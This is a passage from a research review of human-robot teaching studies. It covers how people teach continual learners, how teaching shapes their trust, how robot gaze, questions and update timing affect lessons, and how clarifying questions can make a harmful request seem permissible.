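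Participants watched recorded videos, so they could not see the robot improve. The study shows how people react to single errors of different kinds, but not how their reactions would change if the robot repeated the same error, such as a rude entrance.

### Teaching the same robot five times

A nurse will teach the robot for weeks, but most experiments last less than an hour. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) had 40 students teach a mobile robot the names of household objects in five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. In each session, the students showed the robot five new objects and then asked it to find objects on a table.

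Half of the students had a robot that remembered objects from earlier sessions. The other half had one that trained only on the current session's objects and forgot the rest. Both robots found a little over half of the requested objects in the first session. The robot that remembered earlier objects stayed at that level, while the other dropped to between 22 and 29 percent in the later sessions.

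People mostly taught the robots the same way, despite the differences between them. Neither the type of robot nor the session made a significant difference to how many pictures they took of each object, how many rounds of teaching they did, or how often they retaught an object the robot had just got wrong. The exception was people with robot programming experience who taught the forgetful robot. By the fifth session, they were showing it an average of 11.5 pictures per object, compared with 3.1 from people without that experience who taught the same robot.

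The programmers noticed that the robot was doing badly but didn't find out why. They showed it extra pictures, but their robots were not detectably more accurate than anyone else's. The robot was forgetting old objects, which more pictures of new ones couldn't fix. Showing it the old objects again might have helped, but people did this in only 11 of the 200 sessions. According to the results section, six of the 40 participants did so, but the discussion puts the figure at 45 percent, which looks like a mix-up with the 18 people who retaught objects from the current session.

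The students may also have seen less reason to adjust than a nurse would. It made no difference to them whether the robot could find a stapler, and the experimenter supplied new objects each time, which implied that the old lesson was finished. Lessons about norms have no such endpoint, because the robot will meet closed doors every day. Practice may matter more where teaching is a physical skill, such as guiding a robot's arm through a movement.

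### Is responsive teaching good teaching?

The programmers responded to the robot's failures, but their responses didn't help it. Whether a response helps depends on what the learner needs, and two studies that compare people with an ideal teacher reach different conclusions about this.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which teachers had to change their feedback partway through. A cartoon dog stood on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end, and people used rewards and punishments to teach it to head home from every tile. The dog always started on the tile next to the door. If the teacher rewarded it for going in, it would keep going in and rarely visit the other tiles. The best strategy was to discourage it from going home, draw it to the far end of the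 row, and only then teach it to go right.

An ideal teacher who could see the dog's preferences would need 11 steps on average. People had up to 40 steps per dog. With the kind of dog they taught best, they succeeded about half the time and took about 21 steps when they did. The comparison is slightly unfair to people because Chuang and colleagues left out the 203 dogs that learned in fewer steps than the ideal teacher's average, while that average includes the ideal teacher's own lucky runs.

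To test whether people's adjustments mattered, Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's responses to a given move on a given tile, then used the shuffled responses to train a thousand simulated dogs per participant. None of the dogs learned the task. People were therefore timing their feedback well, since the same feedback was useless when given at the wrong time. This is the strongest evidence here that responsive teaching can help, although the researchers had designed a task that requires it.

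The easiest dog to teach gave almost all its weight to the latest feedback and ignored future rewards. People had less success, between 26 and 33 percent, with dogs that added up or averaged all the feedback for a move. These dogs closely resembled the learners that treat feedback as a message, which had done well in Ho and colleagues' experiments. The dogs may have done worse because the teacher had to reverse her earlier lesson. Suppose the nurse has praised knocking and entering five times at +4.8 and now starts to criticise it at −3.2. A robot that adds up its feedback starts from a total of +24 and needs eight criticisms to fall below zero. One that keeps a tenth of its old estimate and takes nine tenths from the latest feedback drops to −2.4 after a single criticism. Outside a short experiment, this speed is also a drawback, because the robot would abandon a well-established norm after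 one careless remark.

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz set a task that doesn't require teachers to respond to the learner's progress. People taught a robot what counts as a "house" by showing it pairs of paper shapes and saying whether each pair was a house. A house was a pink triangle above a square of any colour, and the size of the pieces didn't matter. The robot kept a list of every rule that fitted the examples so far, and the teacher could ask it questions to check what it knew.

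Five examples are enough to teach the rule, and the teacher can choose them all in advance. She shows one house, then a second that differs from it in every property that doesn't matter. Next she shows three things that are not houses, each differing from a house in just one property that matters. The first example leaves 64 possible rules and the second leaves eight. Each of the last three halves the number, until only the right rule is left.

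The nurse could teach the scope of the knocking norm in the same way. Suppose the robot should knock when a patient's door is closed and there is no emergency, regardless of what it is carrying, the time of day or the corridor. She starts with Ms. Jones's door in the morning, when the robot is carrying medication. Then she uses a patient's door in another corridor in the evening, when it is carrying a dinner tray. Finally she shows three cases where the robot needn't knock, each changing only one condition: an open door, a store cupboard and an emergency. These cases show where the norm stops applying, but they don't prohibit knocking.

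In the first experiment, 24 people taught the physical robot without advice. Sensibly, 22 began with a house, but only two showed a second house that differed from the first in every irrelevant property. Only about a third of the teachers' negative examples were as informative as possible. The others either taught the robot nothing or changed several properties at once. Six people narrowed the robot's list of possible rules to the right one, and they needed about twice as many examples as the optimal teacher. Ten stopped while the robot was still misclassifying some objects.

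Another 20 people taught a simulated version of the robot one concept without advice, then a new concept. For the second lesson, half were told to use as few examples and questions as possible, and the others had the optimal strategy explained to them.

| | No advice (20 people) | "As few as possible" (10 people) | Told the strategy (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed the list to the right rule | 8 | 2 | 3 |
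| Robot ended up classifying everything correctly | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Examples and questions needed for that | 8.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Seconds per example or question | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Estimated total time in seconds | 86 | 80 | 56 |

Asking people to be efficient hardly changed the examples they chose, and some stopped too soon. Explaining the strategy made people slower over each example but faster overall, because they needed far fewer. Most got the two positive examples right, which is enough for the robot to classify everything correctly. They had more trouble with the negative examples, and only one of the ten taught the whole rule in five examples. Typically they kept changing the same property. For example, the nurse would make this mistake if she followed the open door with a half-open one and never got to the cupboard.

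These teachers did not lack motivation, and a short explanation fixed only part of the problem. In a later article, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) note that a good teacher can teach a concept with a boundary by giving the two examples closest to the boundary, one on each side. To teach the robot how near it may stand to a patient, the nurse would show it a distance that is just acceptable and one that is slightly too close.

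The optimal teacher of houses knows exactly how the robot learns, so she never asks a question or reacts to it. The ideal dog trainer reacts at every step because the dog's next move depends partly on chance. A nurse has a harder job than either because she has to guess both how the robot learns and what it has learned so far. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell that their feedback improved the policy.

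When people teach norms, part of their feedback should arguably stay fixed. In simulations by Hsiung and colleagues, far-sighted agents broke fewer rules when the teacher's judgement didn't depend on the agents' current policy. Praise for a half-right entrance may also mislead a robot that takes "good" to mean "this is what we do here", or a second nurse who overhears it. A teacher using a slider has to combine progress and correctness in one number, but in words she can separate them by saying, "Better than yesterday, but you still have to wait for an answer."

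## How teaching changes trust in the learner

A nurse who tells the robot it did "better than yesterday" still has to decide whether to leave it alone on the night shift. Her decision depends on how much she trusts it, and she has formed most of her opinion while teaching it. Teaching might make her a better judge of the robot because she has seen its mistakes. It might also mislead her if she wants her lessons to have worked, or if she remembers the mistakes she corrected better than what the robot got right. Researchers have found that teaching can raise or lower trust.

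### Three measures of trust

In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots*, Chi and Malle (2023) had 220 people teach a simulated robot over 15 trials and measured their trust in three ways. *Momentary trust* is how much the teacher trusts the robot at that point in the lesson. *Perceived trustworthiness* is her broader judgement of the robot's qualities, such as reliability. *Intended reliance* is how willing she would be to depend on it for new tasks.

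Momentary trust changed from trial to trial, depending on how well the robot had done on the previous task, how hard the current task was, and how much the robot had learned so far. Perceived trustworthiness grew more steadily as people gathered evidence, especially when the robot learned fast. Intended reliance rose only for the faster-learning robots.

After a good morning with a robot, a nurse may feel relaxed as it approaches Ms. Jones's door and consider it fairly reliable, yet still not want to send it to a grieving family. A single question about trust would not distinguish these three responses. Intended reliance was the hardest of the three to raise, which is reassuring because it suggests that people don't extend their trust to new tasks merely because they have spent 15 trials with a robot.

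But everyone in this experiment taught the robot, so the experiment can't show whether teaching contributed to their trust. They might have come to trust the robot just as much by watching it improve.

### Teachers compared with supervisors

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, added the missing comparison by randomly assigning people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it while it learned how to behave in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to almost none, on a schedule Chi and Malle set. Participants reported their trust during the session and how much of the improvement they attributed to their own contribution.

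Teachers lost less trust in the robot than supervisors did during its early mistakes. They also came to trust it more to perform additional tasks and took more of the credit for its progress. Chi and Malle report these benefits even when the robot learned slowly.

This can be consistent with the 2023 result, in which intended reliance rose only for faster learners, because that result is about change over a session, while the 2024 result compares teachers with supervisors. Suppose people start out willing to give a slow robot half of their new tasks. If its teachers are still willing to give it half at the end of the session, but its supervisors only 40 percent, then teaching has made a difference even though reliance hasn't risen.

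Random assignment rules out the possibility that trusting people prefer to teach, but it doesn't show which aspect of teaching mattered. Teachers may have paid closer attention, or felt that they could correct mistakes. Supervisors may also have been harsher than ordinary bystanders, since their job is to look for faults. In that case, some of the difference would come from supervising rather than teaching.

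Chi and Malle write that two conflicting earlier studies prompted the experiment, but their abstract doesn't name the studies. Their own 2023 study may be one of them. The clearest conflict in the wider literature is with an experiment on face detection.

### When giving feedback lowers trust

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, including the mistakes, which were missed faces and boxes around things that weren't faces.

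All participants said whether the boxes on each photograph were correct. About half also had to fix errors by deleting or drawing boxes. They were told the program would learn from this, and after each round they waited 45 seconds for a simulated update. The others believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In each group, some people saw the program's accuracy rise from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, some saw it stay at 80 percent, and some saw it fall from 90 to 70 percent. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

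Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected the program trusted it less than those who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed (p < 0.01). They also estimated its accuracy as lower (p < 0.01). The effects were small, and giving corrections accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. The researchers had expected people to trust the program more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't.

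| | Chi and Malle (2024) | Honeycutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Behaving appropriately in a healthcare setting | Finding faces in photographs |
| Visible improvement | From many mistakes to almost none | 20 percentage points in one condition, none or a decline in the others |
| What the comparison group did | Supervised the robot | Judged each photograph but corrected nothing |
| Real control over the learner | None | None |
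| Effect of teaching or correcting on trust | Higher | Lower |

The difference in visible improvement doesn't explain the different results well. If feedback raised trust because people saw improvement, corrections should have harmed trust less when the face detector got better, and there was no sign that they did. But with only about 25 people in each of the six groups, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the robot may have improved much more than the face detector.

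Real control can't explain these results because participants had none in either experiment, but their sense of control might. In the face experiment, they had to correct every error and then wait until the next round to see any result, whereas someone teaching a robot trial by trial can look for the effect of a lesson at the next door. Yet people who saw the face detector improve agreed more strongly that it had used their input correctly than people who saw it stay the same. Believing that their feedback worked was apparently not enough to protect their trust.

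Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections made the errors more memorable. People could quickly confirm a photograph the system had got right but had to work on one it had got wrong, so the errors took up more of their time and perhaps annoyed them. The comparison group had to notice the errors too, which suggests that the work of fixing them was the cause. When a nurse evaluates a robot's proposals, by contrast, saying "good" takes about as much effort as saying "no". Honeycutt and colleagues' explanation is probably the best one, and it implies that trust would suffer if the nurse had to fill in a correction form each time the robot entered a room rudely.

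People may also judge a trainee differently from a tool. Chi and Malle's robot was learning how to behave, and most people expect a beginner to make mistakes. A face detector is a more familiar product, and participants may have expected it to work already. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people teach the same norms to the same robot. Some participants would rewrite each bad plan, while others would only comment on it. The experimenters would tell half of each group that the robot is a trainee.

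### Learners that forget

*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) used a Fetch robot that could forget what it was taught, so a teacher's effort could be wasted. This could not happen with the robot and the face detector discussed above, because neither learned anything. The study extends the project in which students taught a forgetful robot the names of household objects over five sessions, typically a few days apart. It had 60 students, added a third version of the robot and included questionnaires about trust.

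There were two other versions besides the forgetful one. One kept a separate summary of each object, which later objects didn't overwrite. The other stored every picture and retrained on all of them. After each session, the students rated their trust from 1 to 5.

| | Forgets earlier objects | Keeps summaries | Retrains on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found, first session | About 50% | About 50% | About 60% |
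| Objects found, last session | About 25% | About 50% | About 45% |
| Average trust over all sessions | 1.88 | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| Change in trust | Fell from 2.52 to 1.51 | Lower in session 4 than in session 1 | None detected |

Trust in the forgetful robot fell as early as the second session (p = 0.03). Ratings of its competence fell too, but people did not find it less warm, more uncomfortable to be around, or more of a burden to teach.

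Some of the gap in trust between the robots was there in the first session, when people trusted the forgetful robot less than the one that kept summaries (2.52 against 3.07). The forgetful robot had nothing to forget yet and found about as many objects, so perhaps the groups differed by chance. The fall in trust within the forgetful group is therefore better evidence than the comparison between groups.

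*Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust when Interactively Teaching*, a shorter report by Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, covers 40 students and two of the three versions, and appears to draw on mostly the same people. It contrasts the result with Chi and Malle's 2023 study, whose robot had no body and did not really learn. The contrast is partly fair. Repeated teaching did not build trust in any version, even the two that knew more objects each time. But no version got better at finding what people asked for, so the teachers never saw the kind of progress that Chi and Malle's participants saw. All 60 students taught, so there was no group of supervisors to compare them with, and teaching may have reduced the loss of trust without preventing it.

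The students also chose which objects to test. In later sessions, many of those with the forgetful robot asked it mostly for new objects, and on those it did about as well as the robot that kept summaries. A nurse could miss a failing in the same way. If she spends Friday teaching the robot to keep its voice down and then checks only that, her trust will fit what she saw, but she won't find out that the robot has stopped knocking.

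### One mistake from a robot that was doing well

Teachers may have to react to a single mistake as well as to gradual forgetting. *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* (Aliasghari, 2021) examined whether teachers would overlook a small mistake once a robot had clearly improved. First, 173 people rated how serious various robot errors in preparing food were. Another 139 then played the role of teachers to trainee robots.

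As the robots improved, teachers thought better of them. Large errors reduced trust more than small ones, but even a small error could reduce it significantly. The size of the effect was related to people's personality traits, so two nurses might judge the same error differently.

These teachers were not necessarily unfair. Suppose the nurse has seen the robot enter politely 14 times in a row. A common estimate of the robot's reliability adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 15/16, or 94 percent. One rude entrance lowers this to 15/17, or 88 percent, so if she treats it as an ordinary slip, she should lose only a little trust. But if she had concluded that the robot *understood* the norm, the rude entrance suggests that she was wrong, and her estimate of how it will behave in slightly different situations should fall much further.

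This also helps reconcile the result with Chi and Malle's finding that teachers kept more of their trust through mistakes at the start, when a learner is expected to make them. Aliasghari's robots made their mistakes after raising people's expectations. A nurse might forgive a robot for several rude entrances on Monday but lose confidence in it over one on Friday. Researchers could test this directly by placing the same mistake early in some sessions and late in others.

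Teachers can lose trust in a robot and still keep teaching it. Huang and colleagues' viewers gave more specific feedback after errors, which is a sensible response to a robot that needs more help. But Chi and Malle found that trust also affects which teaching method people choose, so misplaced trust may lead them to a method that doesn't suit the robot.

### Taking credit for scripted progress

The robot in the 2024 experiment would have improved by the same amount whatever its teachers said. The teachers still took more credit for its progress than the supervisors did. Any credit they took was a mistake, but an understandable one, because the robot improved when they taught it and they saw nothing in the session to show how it would have done without them.

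A nurse who has been teaching the robot to knock since Monday has the same problem. Suppose the manufacturer updates the robot's software on Wednesday night, and on Thursday it knocks at every door. She will naturally think her lessons have finally worked. She may then keep using a teaching method that does nothing, and recommend it to colleagues on other wards. She may also think she knows what the robot has learned, because she remembers what she taught it.

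Credit could be useful if it makes people more willing to keep teaching. In a controlled study by Tarakli, people who were more involved in teaching a robot were more invested in it. But whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on its transparency and behavior. Together with the face detector case, this gives reason to doubt that involvement alone builds trust.

It is also unclear whether taking credit for a robot's success leads teachers to trust it. Chi and Malle's teachers took more credit and also trusted the robot more. They might have trusted it because they felt responsible for it, or they might have liked it better for some other reason and then been happy to claim its success.

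An experimenter could measure how much a teacher contributed by having her teach a robot that really learns, then comparing it with an identical robot that gets the same practice without her. A hospital could get a rougher estimate by dividing the ward's norms into two halves and teaching the robot only one. If the robot goes from 40 to 90 percent correct on the taught norms and from 40 to 85 percent on the others, most of its progress probably came from something other than the teaching. Lessons on one half might also have improved the robot's performance on the other, so the two halves should have as little in common as possible.

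### Does trust follow reliability?

In the 2024 experiment, teachers and supervisors saw a robot improve on a fixed schedule but came to trust it to different degrees, so their trust must have depended partly on their role and not only on the robot's reliability. The teachers didn't necessarily trust it too much. The robot was almost flawless by the end, so the supervisors may have been too slow to forgive its early mistakes, in which case teaching made people's trust more accurate.

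The face experiment suggests that people can be slow to update their trust. Participants noticed whether the program was getting better or worse, but trust at the end did not detectably differ between those whose program had climbed to 90 percent and those whose program had sunk to 70. They seem to have judged the program on its whole record, which was 80 percent for everyone. That is reasonable for a finished product but not for a learner, whose early mistakes are a poor guide to its later behavior.

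Ayub and colleagues come closest to comparing trust with the reliability of a robot that actually learned. Trust in the forgetful robot fell along with its accuracy. But they detected no change in trust when the accuracy of the robot that retrained on everything dropped from about 60 to 45 percent in the third session. They might have missed a small change, because their statistical test treats each session's ratings as if they came from different people.

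If the nurse trusts the robot too much, she leaves it alone with patients too early, but if she trusts it too little, she may stop using a robot that would have helped. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted, and accidents rose significantly.

None of these experiments tested whether trust in the learner was justified for norms nobody had taught it. Chi and Malle asked people how far they would trust the robot with new tasks, but the robot was scripted and had no abilities outside its script, so the answers couldn't be right or wrong. The students in Ayub's study tested their robot only on objects they had shown it.

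The gap matters more for norms than for many other skills because norms transfer poorly between settings. A robot's progress with closed doors is poor evidence of how it will behave at a deathbed. If it gets 95 percent of taught situations right and 50 percent of untaught ones, and three in ten situations on the night shift are new to it, it will behave appropriately 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5 percent of the time. A nurse who has only seen it in lessons will expect a mistake in about one situation in 20, when the actual rate on the shift is nearly one in five.

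A proper test would use a robot that learns from its teachers, and would leave some norms untaught. After teaching or supervising the robot, participants would predict how it will handle situations involving taught and untaught norms, and then the robot would face those situations. Asking participants to bet a little of their payment on either the robot or a fair coin would show whether they expect the robot to get an untaught norm right more than half the time.

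## How the learner's signals and questions shape the teaching

A nurse can't look inside a robot to see how it will behave on the night shift, so she has to infer what it has learned from its behavior, gestures and questions. Her next feedback depends on what she infers. If the robot slows down near Ms. Jones's door, she may say nothing because she assumes it is about to knock. If it heads straight for the handle, she will probably stop it. Her response then affects what the robot does at the next door, and she draws new conclusions from that.

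These inferences can easily be wrong. If a robot slows down because the floor is wet, a nurse may think it has remembered to knock, say nothing, and miss a chance to teach it. Designers have therefore tried to make robots easier to understand by having them signal what they expect or ask about what they don't know. Most of the experiments involved sorting objects or carrying a mug. A few concerned norms, but their participants judged a robot's conduct rather than teaching it.

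### Showing what the robot expects

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, the learner watches demonstrations and shows at each step what it expects the teacher to do next. It predicts the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

Here θ is one set of preferences the teacher might have, b(θ) is the probability the robot assigns to that set, and P(a | s, θ) is the probability that a teacher with those preferences would take action a in situation s. The sum runs over all the sets the robot considers.

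Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to "go straight in", 0.3 to "knock and wait" and 0.3 to "knock and enter at once". The two knocking options add up to 0.6, so as the nurse walks up to demonstrate, the robot looks at the spot where people knock. It turns its head at 60 percent of its top speed, because a slower movement is meant to show less confidence. Without interrupting the lesson to test the robot, the nurse can see that it expects her to knock, but not that it is undecided about waiting.

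In the online study, where people taught an on-screen agent to sort clutter, objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Everyone taught the task first without signals and then with them. With signals on, the agent moved to the bin it expected before each object went to the right one. There were three kinds of learner:

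| Learner | Teachers' estimate of what it knew | Teachers' examples | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial preference between rules | More accurate for both rules | No shift reported | No difference |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | No clear change | More outer-ring objects | Higher |
| Unable to take shape into account | More accurate for the outer-ring rule | More outer-ring objects, and more examples in total | Lower |

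Teachers adapted their examples to the two learners that had trouble with the outer ring, but this helped only one of them learn. The other couldn't take shape into account and kept guessing wrong, so people kept giving it outer-ring examples it couldn't learn from. These may have damaged what it had right about the inner ring. Its signals were still useful, because they gave people a better idea of what it couldn't do. If a ward robot can't tell whether a patient is asleep, the nurse needs to find that out, even if she wastes some lessons first.

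The session with signals always came second, so practice could explain some of the changes. The researchers chose this order because seeing the signals first would have helped people understand the learner better in the session without them. They also gave everyone a practice round. Practice alone wouldn't easily explain why accuracy rose for one learner and fell for another.

### When people misread a gaze

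The same team then had 17 students teach a physical PR2 robot that started with the strong preference for the nearest bin. It signalled only by turning its head, and nobody told the students what this meant. Nine of them realized that the gaze was related to what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding to acknowledge the lesson when it looked down at the bin in front of it.

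For the nine who understood, the results matched the online study. They showed the robot more outer-ring objects when it signalled, and it became more accurate (p = 0.01). Neither effect was detectable for the other eight, but they too reported that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching.

Misreading the robot's gaze could matter a good deal on a ward. If the nurse says "knock and wait" and the robot glances down at the door handle, she may take this as a nod and move on, when the robot was predicting that she would open the door. The researchers treat the results from 17 students as trends only. They suggest explaining the gaze to people in advance, which would take little effort.

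Teachers made little use of the speed of the signals. Hardly any of the 17 teachers noticed that the robot's head moved at different speeds. Online, varying the agent's speed with its confidence did not improve people's teaching, and they found it easier to know when to stop if the speed was constant.

### Learners that ask for examples

A robot can also ask for the example it needs, so the teacher doesn't have to choose one, which Cakmak and Thomaz's participants found hard. It can keep a list of the rules that still fit its lessons, as their robot did, and ask about a case that splits those rules as evenly as possible. If half of the rules require knocking at an open door and half don't, the teacher's answer about that case removes half the list.

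Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), tried this with Simon, a robot with a head and arms. People taught it four concepts by placing one paper shape above another and saying, for example, whether this was a "house". Simon couldn't speak, so it asked for an example by pointing at the piece it wanted replaced, looking towards a group of shapes and lighting up its ears in the color it wanted. To ask for the small red circle, for instance, it looked at the small circles and turned its ears red. It could also shrug when someone tested it and it wasn't sure of the answer.

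Seven of the nine participants taught a robot, Simon, that asked questions. Only two of the seven worked out what its gestures meant, and one of those two didn't do so until the third concept. One of the other five thought Simon's red ears meant that it was angry.

| | Understood the questions (2 people) | Robot asked nothing (2 people) | Misread the questions (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what the robot learned | 94% | 80% | 71% |
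| Minutes spent teaching | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Examples that taught the robot nothing | 12% (one person) | 16% | 30% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the paper elsewhere gives 71 percent as the combined accuracy of the last two groups. The pattern is still plausible. Chao and colleagues suggest that people with a silent robot kept track of their own examples and worked through the possibilities systematically. Those who misread the gestures seemed to assume that the robot was keeping track, so they gave it more or less random examples whenever it looked unsure. If so, people can teach a robot less well when they misunderstand its questions than when it asks none.

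The two who understood the questions still weren't entirely happy with them. One was glad not to have to keep track, but grew sceptical when the robot stopped asking and added examples of his own just in case. The other thought he could choose better examples than the robot and said he wanted to "disobey" it. The two with the silent robot wished it would ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand. A nurse will probably want to be able to postpone the robot's questions, especially while looking after a patient.

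### Naming what the robot has not understood

A robot that can speak doesn't need to signal with colored ears, but it still has to work out what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from an ambiguity in demonstrations. Suppose the nurse demonstrates three deliveries. She waits five, five and six seconds after knocking, then stands 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the bed. The robot can conclude that waiting matters, but it can't tell whether she doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't thinking about it.

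In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

where φᵢ measures a feature of the demonstration, such as distance from the bed, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θᵢ is, so more of them won't settle the matter. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the teacher were attending to them. It says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account.

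Twelve people tested the explanations by guiding a real robot arm as it carried a mug. They knew the robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. The robot's starting data left one of these objectives unclear. Each participant gave new demonstrations in three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot carry the mug using what it had learned so far, and after the robot had named the unclear feature. The experimenters made sure the robot named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify the unclear one by itself.

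The robot improved only after explanations, by 0.021 on a scale where the worst and best available behaviors are 1 apart. It got worse by 0.018 after a plain request and by 0.016 after showing its behavior. These changes are small, and much of the difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it learned under the assumption that the new demonstrations were mainly about the named feature. Without that assumption, it got worse by 0.017 even after explanations. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

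So the explanation may have helped mostly by telling the robot how to interpret the answer. It also changed what people did. Those who received it usually said they had emphasized the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But people who received the explanation also became less consistent about the other features. This would be a problem for teaching norms, because a nurse showing the robot how close to stand may not bother to wait after knocking. The robot should learn only about distance from that demonstration.

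Explanations did not detectably reduce the effort people reported. Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred the plain request. One participant who preferred watching the robot said it was easier to make a small change to an existing movement.

The method for finding gaps has two weaknesses that matter for norms. It looks for features that vary a lot, so if the nurse only demonstrates at closed doors, the robot has no reason to ask about open ones. It also uses a language model to discard features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This worked well in simulations with an apple and a fork on a table, but it might discard the local habits that an outsider wouldn't guess. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, which might partly solve this problem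 if the feature got past the filter.

### Robots that learn later, or not at all

When the robot rolls into the next room right after the nurse has told it to knock, she will probably conclude that it didn't understand. But it may have stored the instruction and be due to update its policy overnight. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, classify robots by how closely their updates follow the teaching, which they call *coupling*:

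| Coupling | When the robot updates | After "knock and wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | It keeps rolling in |
| Singular | Once, usually after all the teaching | It starts to knock the next day |
| Iterative | After each episode or part of a task | It knocks on its next delivery |
| Step | Continuously | It stops in front of this door |

Many robots combine several of these. One might adjust its grip continuously but revise its route only at the end of the day.

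Dallas and colleagues started with the 195 works in the reference list of Baraka and colleagues' survey and kept the 20 in which people taught robots in a way that influenced their behavior. They placed each study on the scale twice, once by when the robot actually updated and once by what its teachers could see. They describe this as a preliminary effort, not a systematic review. The studies differ in their robots, tasks and algorithms, so a comparison between levels can't show that the timing of the updates caused the results.

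In three of the studies, the robots didn't learn, but scripted movements, gaze or other responses made them appear to. People changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to suit the robot, though none of these changes affected what it did later. In one of these studies, by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, the robot's gaze made it seem to be learning continuously. The experiments on trust in scripted learners rely on the same illusion.

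People evidently respond to signs of learning even when no learning takes place. This helps researchers study teaching, but it would waste a nurse's time on a hospital ward. If a robot nods at every instruction but can't store any of them, she may spend a week teaching it before noticing that it isn't learning.

People can also teach better when they have a misleading impression of the learner. In another study that Dallas and colleagues discuss, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over, but in one condition it moved to a new position between them, which made it seem to be learning as it went. People in that condition considered varied demonstrations more important, and the robot learned more from what they showed it. The new positions may have made the demonstrations more varied regardless of what people believed, so the illusion may not have caused the improvement.

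When a robot learned only once, at the end of the session, people tended to give it redundant demonstrations. In one comparison, they also took longer and reported more mental effort than people whose robot learned during the session and asked for particular examples. A few of the 20 studies combined continuous learning with occasional requests for feedback, but none used a robot that learned only through continuous updates, so there is little evidence about the kind of learner that would behave most like a human pupil. A robot that updates overnight could at least tell the nurse, "I'll start doing that tomorrow", so that she doesn't repeat the instruction at every door.

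### Questions that make a bad request seem acceptable

A learner's clarifying question can mislead the teacher about what the learner is willing to do. If someone tells a robot to punch the student and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob, it seems willing to punch one of them, because people normally ask only for information they need. If the robot then refuses to punch Alice, it still seems willing to punch Bob. Robots have made this mistake because their software asked about any ambiguous phrase before checking whether the request was permissible.

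In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) describes two experiments he ran with Tom Williams on the effects of such questions. In the first, 60 people imagined a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Then some imagined telling the robot to "inspect the computer" and others to "destroy the computer". In both cases the robot asked whether they meant the left or the right computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

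The second experiment used videos of a real robot and a request to knock over a computer, and the analysis covered 58 people. In both experiments, people who had seen the improper exchange moved further towards "permissible" than those who had seen the harmless one, both in their own judgement and in what they thought the robot believed. In the video experiment, the difference was large, at about one standard deviation for each question. The Bayes factor for people's own judgement was about 310, meaning the data were about 310 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none.

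The robot's question may not have caused this. The two groups also heard different requests, and Jackson acknowledges that hearing a person ask for a computer to be knocked over could have been enough to produce the effect. People may have assumed that a polite colleague had a good reason, such as the computer already being broken. If so, they were making an exception to the norm without caring about it any less. The experiments also measured only what people said, and participants had no opportunity to damage anything.

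### Checking before asking

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, propose that the robot should check every possible meaning of a request before it says anything. It simulates each one in a copy of its model of the world and discards any that would require a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be impossible to carry out. What it says next depends on how many are left:

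- If none are left, it explains why it can't do any of them.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant this one, and does it.
- If several are left, it asks which of these the person meant, and doesn't offer the others.

In their example, a robot hears "get the vase" when there are two vases, a plastic one and one too fragile for it to handle. It says it assumes the person wants the plastic one, explains that it can't get the other, and fetches the plastic vase. Similarly, if the nurse sends a ward robot to "the patient at the end of the corridor" and one of the two rooms there is an isolation room it mustn't enter, it would go to the other room. It could deliver lunch to the wrong person this way, so Jackson and Williams suggest the robot should ask for confirmation first where mistakes would be serious.

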